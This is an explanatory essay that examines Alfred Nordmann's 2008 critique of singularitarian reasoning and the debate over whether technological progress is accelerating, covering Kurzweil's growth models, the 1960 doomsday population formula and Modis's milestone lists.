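# Critiques of singularitarian reasoning and the debate over whether technological progress is accelerating

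## What the singularity is, and the case made against it in 2008

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for anyone to foresee, usually because machines smarter than people control it. A singularitarian is someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should act accordingly, though critics use the word more loosely for anyone who predicts one. People in computing disagree about the idea, and much of their disagreement is over whether technological progress has been speeding up.

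In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University in Germany, found "sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking, and irresponsibility" in the case for a singularity. He said the problems began with the assumption that technological advances have accelerated. That assumption still matters to arguments about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini examine the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) will transform society. They conclude that the two sides disagree mostly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself.

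### Three ideas with one name

The statistician I. J. Good made the earliest of the arguments now grouped under the name "singularity". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument starts from a definition and does not depend on a chart of past progress. It also does not establish how hard each further improvement would be. If every step takes much more effort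 than the one before, a machine that can design a slightly better successor does not produce a runaway.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, emphasized prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be "a point where our models must be discarded". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" in a remark about accelerating progress, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, while Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He saw four ways to reach it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the last depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably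 steady curve for decades. Mainly because of that trend, he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same range of dates.

He also said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Forecasters in this field rarely say so plainly what would show they were wrong.

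The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the claim about history central. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each advance helps to produce the next. He argued that people underestimate what is coming because they expect change at the pace they remember. He dated human-level hardware and software to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, when, on his projections, the computing hardware in production would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that nothing in particular need happen at that threshold, and that the machines he forecast for the early 2030s ought to be disruptive enough already. Kurzweil has not changed these dates. The publisher's text for his later book again forecasts AI beyond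 human level by the end of the 2020s and a singularity by 2045.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, sorted these ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007). His definitions make it fairly clear which of them depend on the historical record, though he did not ask that question himself.

| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim | Does it need past acceleration? |
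|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Yes |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do | No, though Vinge's dates need the hardware trend to continue |
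| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, on average | No |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might predict technology in 2099 by extending today's rate of hardware improvement past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school holds that no such prediction is possible, while the explosion school holds that the forecast progress would be far too slow, because the new minds would work at the speed of transistors.

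In practice people mixed the schools freely, and Yudkowsky complained about the resulting "Singularity paste". Vinge, for example, opened his paper by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century. Yet his main argument does not depend on acceleration, and even his dates require only steady exponential growth (a constant doubling time) in hardware. So a critic who attacks acceleration disputes a claim that many singularitarians believed, but their arguments may not have depended on it.

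### Nordmann's argument

Nordmann's essay is short and conversational, and he did not number his points. They come to six.

1. **Technological progress has not accelerated.** Nordmann, born in 1956, argued that he had seen less of it than his parents, and less again than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. He allowed one large exception, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months that goes by the name of Moore's Law. The Foresight Institute, in *What Singularity?*, took him to mean that progress is slowing down. That is a stronger claim than a lack of acceleration, and his comparison of generations does imply it.

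2. **The famous productivity curve shows the spread of capitalism.** The chart he had in mind runs from the dawn of humanity to the present, rises very gently until about 1750 and then shoots almost straight up. Nordmann credited an economic system that depends on growth. New markets and a finer division of labour can raise output without any new machine. He made no attempt to say how much of the rise came from each cause, though, and this chart was only one of the singularitarians' exhibits: Kurzweil also leaned on trends in computer memory, communications and DNA sequencing.

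3. **Even a real trend does not license extrapolation without limit.** Moore's Law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to keep to it. The engineers who kept to it never denied that it would meet physical limits. Singularitarians, Nordmann said, simply assumed that nanotechnology would carry it further. Kurzweil at least had a reply ready. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but he treated Moore's Law as the fifth "paradigm" of computing and expected three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth.

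4. **Carrying a trend from one field into another is wishful.** Besides early brain-machine interfaces, Nordmann used the "lab on a chip", a device that makes many biochemical measurements on a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts foresaw a second Moore's Law in medical diagnosis. But measurements are not diagnoses. Without large advances in systems biology, pathology and physiology, he argued, nobody could do much with the extra data, and doctors already had more physiological information than they could profitably use.

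5. **The result diverts public debate from present problems.** The blood-chip forecast had produced a worry of its own, that physicians would soon be telling patients about coming diseases for which they had no cure. Nordmann thought that people who debated this were neglecting the problems of technological changes already under way.

6. **Experts who must trust one another have little reason to object.** Scientists are quick to attack extravagant claims within their own disciplines. A project that joins electronics to physiology and cognitive science leaves each of them dependent on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and all of them hope that the combination will pay off. So, in Nordmann's phrase, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

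Unlike the other points, the point about trust explains how a bad argument could survive among clever people. It cannot show that the argument is bad, because a sound forecast that drew on many disciplines would require just as much trust. Nordmann raised it to answer his own question of how the singularitarians had "gotten away with it".

### The special report around the essay

Nordmann wrote for the June 2008 special report on the singularity in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. The editors' introduction, Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture*, mentioned that some people call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" and dismissed Kurzweil's hope of indefinite life with the words "we all know it's wrong". But Zorpette distinguished that hope from other versions of the idea, and he said that most of the contributors had no public record of embracing or rejecting the singularity.

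The contributors disagreed a good deal. The science writer John Horgan, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, thought the brain far too complex to reproduce in a computer soon. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, expected people to create machine consciousness eventually, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios describe. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was also confident that machines would become conscious, but he was less hopeful about uploading human minds into them. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold and Nordmann were all doubtful. The editors gave Vinge the last word. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's Law is named, also told the magazine's readers in 2008 that a singularity would probably never occur, according to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010).

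The economist Robin Hanson took the most interesting position for the dispute about acceleration, because he agreed with Nordmann about the recent record and still expected a singularity. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that figures for world output from 1950 to 2003 gave little support to the idea that growth or innovation had been speeding up lately. Over a much longer span he saw eras of steady growth with rare, sudden jumps between them. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy settled at a doubling time of about 15 years. Machines that could replace human labour might cause another jump of the same kind, he argued, with growth 60 to 250 times faster. (The article turns this into a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those multiples gives roughly three weeks to three months.)

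The printed opening made Hanson sound surer than he was. He explained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his last draft had said the economy "may" follow such a break, but the magazine printed "I expect it to". He had already examined the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version and published thirteen sets of comments along with Vinge's response.

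### What readers objected

The magazine printed readers' comments under the essay, and many are just abuse or applause. Two objections are better than that.

One concerns the choice of inventions. A drawing titled "Age of Invention" accompanied the essay and compared the technologies of the grandmother's lifetime with those of Nordmann's own. A reader named Julien Couvreur joked that the result depended on the size of the icons, since the light bulb was very large and the personal computer very small. More seriously, he argued that the drawing could not prove anything because it depended on which innovations someone had selected, and he asked what metric Nordmann would use. Another reader, who signed as Gunome, added that people recognise a great invention only after it has spread, so any list drawn up today will include too few recent ones. A third, TomC, shared Nordmann's impression at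 first, but then tried to list the changes since about 1957 that had a major effect on people's lives and came up with dozens.

This objection seriously weakens the comparison of generations as evidence, but it does not show that progress has accelerated. TomC's long list is also a selection, and he gave no matching list for the years before 1957.

The other objection was that a singularity does not depend on past acceleration. TomC wrote that a history of accelerating technology is "only supporting evidence, not a necessary condition" for a singularity. In his view, it depends on whether people can assemble enough processing power to produce an AI that improves itself. A reader called Babua similarly argued that Moore's Law will surely meet a physical limit, but that the limit may lie well beyond what a self-improving machine requires. Hanson granted that Nordmann had reasonably questioned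 whether progress had accelerated over the last century, but replied that his own reasons for expecting a singularity did not depend on that acceleration.

The readers seem to be right here. Nordmann mentions machines that "perfect themselves" near the start of the essay but never returns to them, so he doesn't answer Good's argument. His warnings about extrapolation still have some force, because anyone who uses a hardware curve to predict when the self-improving machine will arrive, as Vinge did, is relying on that curve to continue.

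### Three charges

Nordmann did not say which of his points supported which accusation, but most of them fall into place without much forcing.

*Sloppy reasoning* covers the claim that technological progress is not accelerating, the interpretation of the productivity curve, and the warning against extrapolating trends indefinitely. The first two are questions of fact that better data could in principle settle. The third is a point of logic and would hold even if every chart showed acceleration.

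Nordmann called the blood-chip and brain-interface forecasts *wishful thinking*. They treat a trend in one quantity as a substitute for all the other work that the promised result would need. Zorpette also accused believers of wishful thinking, but for picking dates for the singularity early enough to save their own lives, so either complaint could be fair without the other.

The charge of *irresponsibility* covers the diversion of public debate and the failure of experts to challenge one another. It depends on the other two charges, because attention to a singularity is a diversion only if a singularity is unlikely or remote. Winkler Cham, another of the readers, thought the singularity was neither safe nor settled enough to dismiss. He saw the idea as a warning of "a whole new level of existential risk" and called Nordmann's dismissal irresponsible.

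## What it means for progress to accelerate

Nordmann denied that technological progress has accelerated, but he made an exception for Moore's Law. Whether it is an exception depends on what "accelerate" means. Computing power that doubles every two years grows by a larger amount each year, but its doubling time stays the same. Some writers call that acceleration and others don't, so people who agree on the figures can still disagree about whether progress is speeding up.

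### Five growth curves

Suppose five quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. Nobody could tell them apart from those two measurements, but their values soon diverge. In the formulas, x is the quantity and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = 1 + t/10 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
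| Exponential | x = 2^(t/10) | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Superexponential (a double exponential) | x = 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | x = 20/(20 − t) | 1 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 4 | x = 4/(1 + 3^(1 − t/10)) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time is constant. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, notes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that growth of 1% a year means a doubling about every 70 years, and that a doubling every 18 months means growth of about 60% a year.

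Superexponential growth is any growth whose doubling time shrinks. The double exponential in the table takes 10 years over its first doubling, 5.8 over its second and 4.2 over its third, but it has a finite value at every date. Hyperbolic growth is the special case that reaches infinity at a finite date, because its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 20 years. In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity nears its ceiling.

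The exponential row adds 1 in the first decade, then 2, 4 and 8 in the following decades. This is acceleration in the everyday sense, but not in the stricter sense, which requires a falling doubling time. In that stricter sense, a Moore's Law with a fixed doubling time does not contradict Nordmann's claim.

An exponential also has no date at which it becomes singular. A mathematical singularity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, is a point where a function no longer has a value, usually because it has gone to infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) conceded that his curves have no such point and that growth rates stay finite. His singularity is "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when change outruns the ability of unenhanced people to follow it. But an exponential has no such phase either. If it is drawn so that the latest value touches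 the top of the page, the last doubling fills the upper half, whether the graph ends in 1950 or 2050. Kevin Kenny, a reader of the Princeton CITP post, likewise wrote that an exponential looks the same wherever you stand on it. So Kurzweil needs a threshold from outside the curve, such as the speed of human thought, to say when the singularity arrives.

Felten went further and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. That seems too strong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on the post that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but he thought the open question was whether they could reach 10% or 100% a year before hitting a limit. He suggested that most people would count that as a singularity even though nothing became infinite.

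### Why early data cannot settle the matter

Compare an exponential that doubles every ten years with two logistic curves that start out at almost the same speed.

| | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 80 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 63.6 | 250 | 929 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 60.2 | 204 | 506 |

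After sixty years and about six doublings, the lowest of the three curves is only 6% below the highest. Anyone whose measurements were off by that much could fit all three equally well, and could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000, 10,000 or nonexistent. By year 100, the highest curve is twice the lowest. The lowest is then adding more per year than at any other time, so a person living through it would probably feel that progress had never been faster.

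If Kurzweil is right that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, the limits of the current one matter little. But a curve fitted to the current technology can't show whether a successor will appear.

On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upwards stand for equal multiples, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth bends upwards. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that a switch from one exponential to a faster one also bends the line upwards while the switch lasts. An upward bend may therefore mean that growth feeds on itself, or only that there was a one-time switch to a faster rate.

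### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil claimed acceleration in the strict sense and offered equations for it. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = c₂V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil called this a formula for "accelerating" returns, using the quotation marks himself, and also a "regular Moore's Law".

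His data seemed to call for more. He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines across the twentieth century, and he found a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. So he added N, the total spending on computation, and let it grow exponentially at some rate g. Knowledge then grows as dW/dt = c₂NV. With N = e^(gt), the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially, and the solution is

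W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, as he said. (The solution printed in his essay is something else. It has the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², and there the growth rate climbs only in a straight line. The slip does no harm to his conclusion, because his equations do give the result he wanted.)

A bigger difficulty is that the model's doubling time shrinks only because the model assumes that spending rises exponentially. The feedback behind the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance helps produce the next, yields only steady exponential growth in the model. If spending on computing levelled off as a share of the economy and the economy grew slowly, most of the acceleration would disappear.

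Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data, in which calculations per second per $1,000 equal 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). It gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Extending the formula gives about eight months in 2050 and four months in 2100, and the doubling time keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. His three measured doubling times would also fit a series of separate exponentials, each a little faster than the last, but he didn't test that alternative.

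Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec debated which equations of this kind reach infinity. The answer depends on how much computing power each addition to knowledge brings and whether people or computers do the research.

| Power from knowledge | Growth of knowledge | What happens to V |
|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | dW/dt = 1 (people work at a steady pace) | Exponential |
| V = W | dW/dt = V (computers do the work) | Exponential |
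| V = W | dW/dt = NV, with N growing exponentially | Double exponential, finite at every date |
| V = W² | dW/dt = V | Infinite at a finite date |
| V = e^W | dW/dt = V | Infinite at a finite date |

In the last row, dW/dt = e^W has the solution W = −ln(t₀ − t), so V = 1/(t₀ − t), a hyperbola. The same assumption about knowledge leads to an ordinary Moore's Law when people do the research and to a literal singularity when computers do.

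Kurzweil called V = c₁W a conservative assumption because innovations tend to multiply one another. A better circuit, a better wiring method and a better processor design each raise computing power by their own factor. Taken at face value, this reasoning supports V = e^W. Combined with his second equation, that would make computing power infinite on a definite date, which is a little awkward for Kurzweil because he said this does not happen. The behaviour of later models of self-improving AI depends on much the same choice of exponent.

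### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known prediction in the essay is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He derived the figure from the "paradigm shift rate", his name for the overall pace of technical change, which he said was doubling every decade.

If the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its closing rate, the first decade of the century runs at twice the starting rate and yields 20 years of progress, the second yields 40, and the tenth yields 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives half that, 10,230. If the rate rises smoothly, as it presumably would, the total is about 14,800. Kurzweil seems to have used closing rates, since they also produce his figure of 25 calendar years for a century of progress. The first two decades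 yield 60 years of progress, and the next five years, at eight times the starting rate, yield the other 40. With smooth growth, a century of progress would take about 30 calendar years.

The 20,000-year figure is therefore about 40% too high even on its own premise, but the premise is the bigger problem. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* infers a growth rate of 7% a year from that figure and applies it to the past. At that rate, progress doubles every decade, so people would have made as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. The post calls this absurd by any reasonable definition of progress.

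Kurzweil's partial answer is that the acceleration was itself accelerating, so earlier doublings took longer and the past contains more progress than a fixed ten-year doubling allows. But he also estimated that the progress of the whole twentieth century equalled only 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If that rate had doubled every ten years from then on, the world would have matched the century's progress, including antibiotics, aircraft, computers and nuclear power, by about 2015. Few people would say that it did, though nobody can prove them right without a unit for measuring progress.

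Kurzweil's formula for computing doesn't supply a quantity that doubles every decade. Under that formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys was doubling about every 14 months in 2000, while its percentage growth rate doubles about every 57 years. His comparison with past progress also varies. According to the summary of a talk by Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, the next 90 years would bring changes equal to those of the last 10,000 years. That is a much smaller claim than 10,000 years of progress at today's rate, since on his account progress was very slow for nearly all of the last 10,000 years.

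### The formula that ended on 13 November 2026

On 4 November 1960, the journal Science published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their growth formula had a singularity on the date in the title, when the number of people on Earth would become infinite if past growth continued.

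They began with dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a its percentage growth rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. In most species crowding lowers a, and the population follows a logistic curve, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do. People, the three argued, are different because they communicate and can act together against nature, so a larger population might raise a. They wrote a = a₀N^(1/k), which leads to

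N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the feedback more concretely: more people make more discoveries, which feed more people.

Von Foerster's group fitted the formula to 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k = 0.990, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and t₀ = 2026.87, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. The estimates lay about 7% from the curve on average, a good match over nearly two thousand years. The group calculated that, with the population data available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Alexander notes that the choice of a Friday the thirteenth was mostly a joke.

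With k so close to 1, the population's doubling time is always about half the time left. In 1960 that meant about 33 years, and by the middle of 2025 it would have meant nine months. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts that demographers objected early on that people can't double their numbers faster than a pregnancy allows. One critic, Harold Dorn, predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". A chemical-industry witness nevertheless cited the forecast to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as an argument for pesticides, and in 1971 it appeared in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

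Dorn was wrong about the timing. In the 1970s and 1980s the formula came closer to the truth than many demographers' projections did, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern says population began to fall short of the formula around 1993.

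Yet Alexander says that population left the hyperbolic path in 1961. These dates are consistent because the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, about thirty years before the population itself fell behind the curve. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* relays a remark that Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, made to *Popular Science*, that von Foerster's picture was right at just the moment it stopped being right. The formula required a growth rate of only about 1.5% a year in 1960, and actual growth stayed above that long enough to put the population ahead of the curve. By 1993 the formula required almost 3%.

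The world population was 8.3 billion on 1 July 2026 and growing at 0.83% a year, according to United Nations estimates in El Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026). The US Census Bureau projected 8.2 billion for that month, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). The formula gives about 470 billion for 1 July. On 13 November, the population was still about 8.3 billion, and the UN expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports.

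The trend ended because people chose to have fewer children than they could feed, not because food or space ran out. Von Foerster and his colleagues had urged people to do this, and estimated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate is now slightly below that level.

### What a claim of acceleration has to state

Population is unusually easy to measure because everyone agrees on what to count. Anyone making a claim about "progress" first has to specify a quantity, and whether they mean its yearly increase or its percentage growth rate. Neither Kurzweil's prediction of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century nor Nordmann's impression that he has seen less change than his grandmother did meets this requirement.

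A claim about acceleration also has to give a baseline. Population growth of 0.83% a year is more than eight times the 0.1% that Christiano gave for an earlier era, so growth has accelerated over the long run, but it has slowed since the early 1960s. Readers should know when a writer has chosen to report only one of these trends.

Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years assumed that his formula was the right kind, but other curves also fit the population record reasonably well. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100, with k = 1.17, gives a reasonably good fit. Physics of Risk's *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limit to growth and also fits reasonably well. A close fit to one curve is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried the others on the same data, and preferably on later data not used to fit any of them.

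By 1990 the doomsday formula for population had thirty years of good forecasts behind it, but that record wasn't enough to justify trusting it. The sign that it would fail was that the growth rate had stopped rising, because birth rates were falling. According to the Foresight Institute article, superexponential growth is fairly common in financial markets and usually means a bubble, in which prices rise because buyers are copying one another. The curve has the same shape whether or not the growth has a lasting cause, so anyone who wants to extend it has to say what is driving the growth and why that will continue.

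## Counting milestones and inventions

One way to measure progress is to list important events, such as the first cells, the printing press and the transistor, with their dates and check whether they come closer together. Kurzweil did this and concluded that the gaps were shrinking towards a singularity. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, counted inventions differently and concluded that innovation had peaked in the nineteenth century.

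### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots a list of events from the origin of life to the computer. Each event is a point whose horizontal position shows how long ago it happened and whose vertical position shows the time until the next event on the list.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis compiled most of the data that Kurzweil used. These are the last eight of Modis's 28 milestones, with the two numbers used to plot each one.

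| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Democracy, Greek city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 |
| Modern physics, radio, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
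| Internet, human genome | 5 | – |

Both axes are logarithmic, because on linear axes all of human history would be squeezed into one corner. The points then fall near a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking from about a billion years to decades. According to *The 21st Century Singularity*, this version of the chart appeared in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, before the version in his 2005 book.

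To counter the suspicion that he had chosen events that suited his argument, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists of events together. They came from sources as different as the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and all followed roughly the same line.

### What forgetting does to a list

Suppose a chronicler records only the events of 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, each half the age of the event that begins it. Plotted against those ages, the gaps fall on a straight line, whatever else happened in those centuries. The line reaches zero on the day the chronicler writes. A chronicler with the same habit in 1900 would have recorded events from 900, 1400, 1650 and 1775, and that line would have reached zero in 1900.

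Modis's milestones follow this rule rather well. Each of the 27 gaps between them, from the Big Bang to the Internet, is between 35% and 90% of the age of the event that starts it, and the median is 51%.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this problem in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), after building a converging list of his own. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Agriculture came 128 lifetimes before that date, writing 64, the ancient Greeks 32, and so on, halving each time, down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. He told readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the end point himself.

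Schmidhuber pointed out that the historians Kurzweil drew on were all alive at the same time and probably shared a bias. A historian in 1525 might have picked out European printing (about 1444), the voyage to America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would shrink to zero in 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people and societies may give equal space in memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past. Events would then seem to accelerate towards the present to people in any century.

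This weakens the defence that 15 lists agree. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the line, but it can't rule out a habit that all the compilers shared. The line also doesn't depend much on when events happened. Modis dates the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago, nearly twice as far back as Schmidhuber does, yet both get a regular series of shrinking gaps.

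A blogger at Washington Monthly noticed the convergence on the present but did not mention memory. He asked why, if the line was right, the singularity was 40 years away rather than imminent. Kurzweil replied that it isn't valid to extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that the time axis has to be linear. His point is fair, but changing the axis does not add the events that the compilers left out.

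The writer Kevin Kelly criticized Kurzweil's argument in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but which an outsider can hardly see past. A singularity of that kind does not require the gaps between milestones to reach zero on any date, but it does require them to have actually shrunk, and the memory argument casts doubt on whether they have.

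Forgetting probably does not explain the whole pattern. Writing, printing and computers all appeared in the last few per cent of human existence, regardless of what chroniclers chose to record. But the chart would show a straight line with or without real acceleration, so it is poor evidence either way. Lists compiled in 1500 or 1800 would provide a better test, because if forgetting produces the line, each list should converge near the date it was compiled.

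### Modis and the peak of change

Modis used 13 lists with 302 dates, including a list of his own that he added partly because, among the others, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a one-year calendar and seemed to be choosing events to fill each slot. The most recent points, which matter most for any forecast, therefore rest largely on Modis's own choices. Modis later conceded that he had not succeeded very well in finding independent sources. In *The Singularity Myth* he accused Kurzweil and other singularitarians of "para-science" for failing to verify data and estimate uncertainties.

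His method of merging the lists also favours a regular pattern. He sorted the dates into time slots that widen logarithmically into the past, choosing the slots so that each held one cluster of events, and counted each cluster as one milestone. One milestone per widening slot will always produce gaps roughly proportional to age, even if, as he said, the clusters were visible in the data before he chose the slots.

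To turn dates into a measure of change, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important. It follows that

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone.

So his "complexity" is the reciprocal of the gap between milestones. He fitted two curves to it, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. He plotted both against the milestone's number (27th, 28th and so on) instead of its calendar date. A constant percentage rise in complexity per milestone makes each gap a fixed fraction of the one before, so the curve Modis calls exponential is hyperbolic in calendar time.

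He preferred the logistic curve, which passed a standard test of fit at a 70% confidence level, compared with 30% for the exponential. But a score of 30% does not rule out the exponential, and his preference rests mainly on the latest gap, the 45 years between the cluster around the transistor and the Internet. His exponential implies a gap of about 29 years. On the logistic curve, change was fastest around 1990 and has been slowing since.

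The exponential and logistic curves gave very different forecasts. In an update, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) calculated that the exponential required new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but he saw none on the scale of the Internet or nuclear energy. The logistic put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, and he suggested that the first might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields.

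In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dated it to 2023, earlier than he had forecast. He refitted his curve to human history since the domestication of fire and now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. He still thinks change is at its peak.

That conclusion looks less secure than he makes it sound. The gap from the Internet (1995) to AI (2023) is 28 years, shorter than the previous gap of 45 years, so by his own measure change had sped up. His estimate of the peak also moved. In 2002 he placed it just before the Internet, then the latest milestone, and in 2025 he placed it about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. The logistic still did better than the exponential, because it missed AI's date by ten years, while the exponential predicted five milestones by 2021 and none occurred.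 But Modis decides which milestones count, and adding the smartphone or gene editing would change the score for the same years.

He tried to broaden the sources for the new list by writing to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each added one or two events to a list he had shown them, so they were not choosing independently. He took another 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. ChatGPT was trained on existing histories, so its output very likely reflects how those histories select events.

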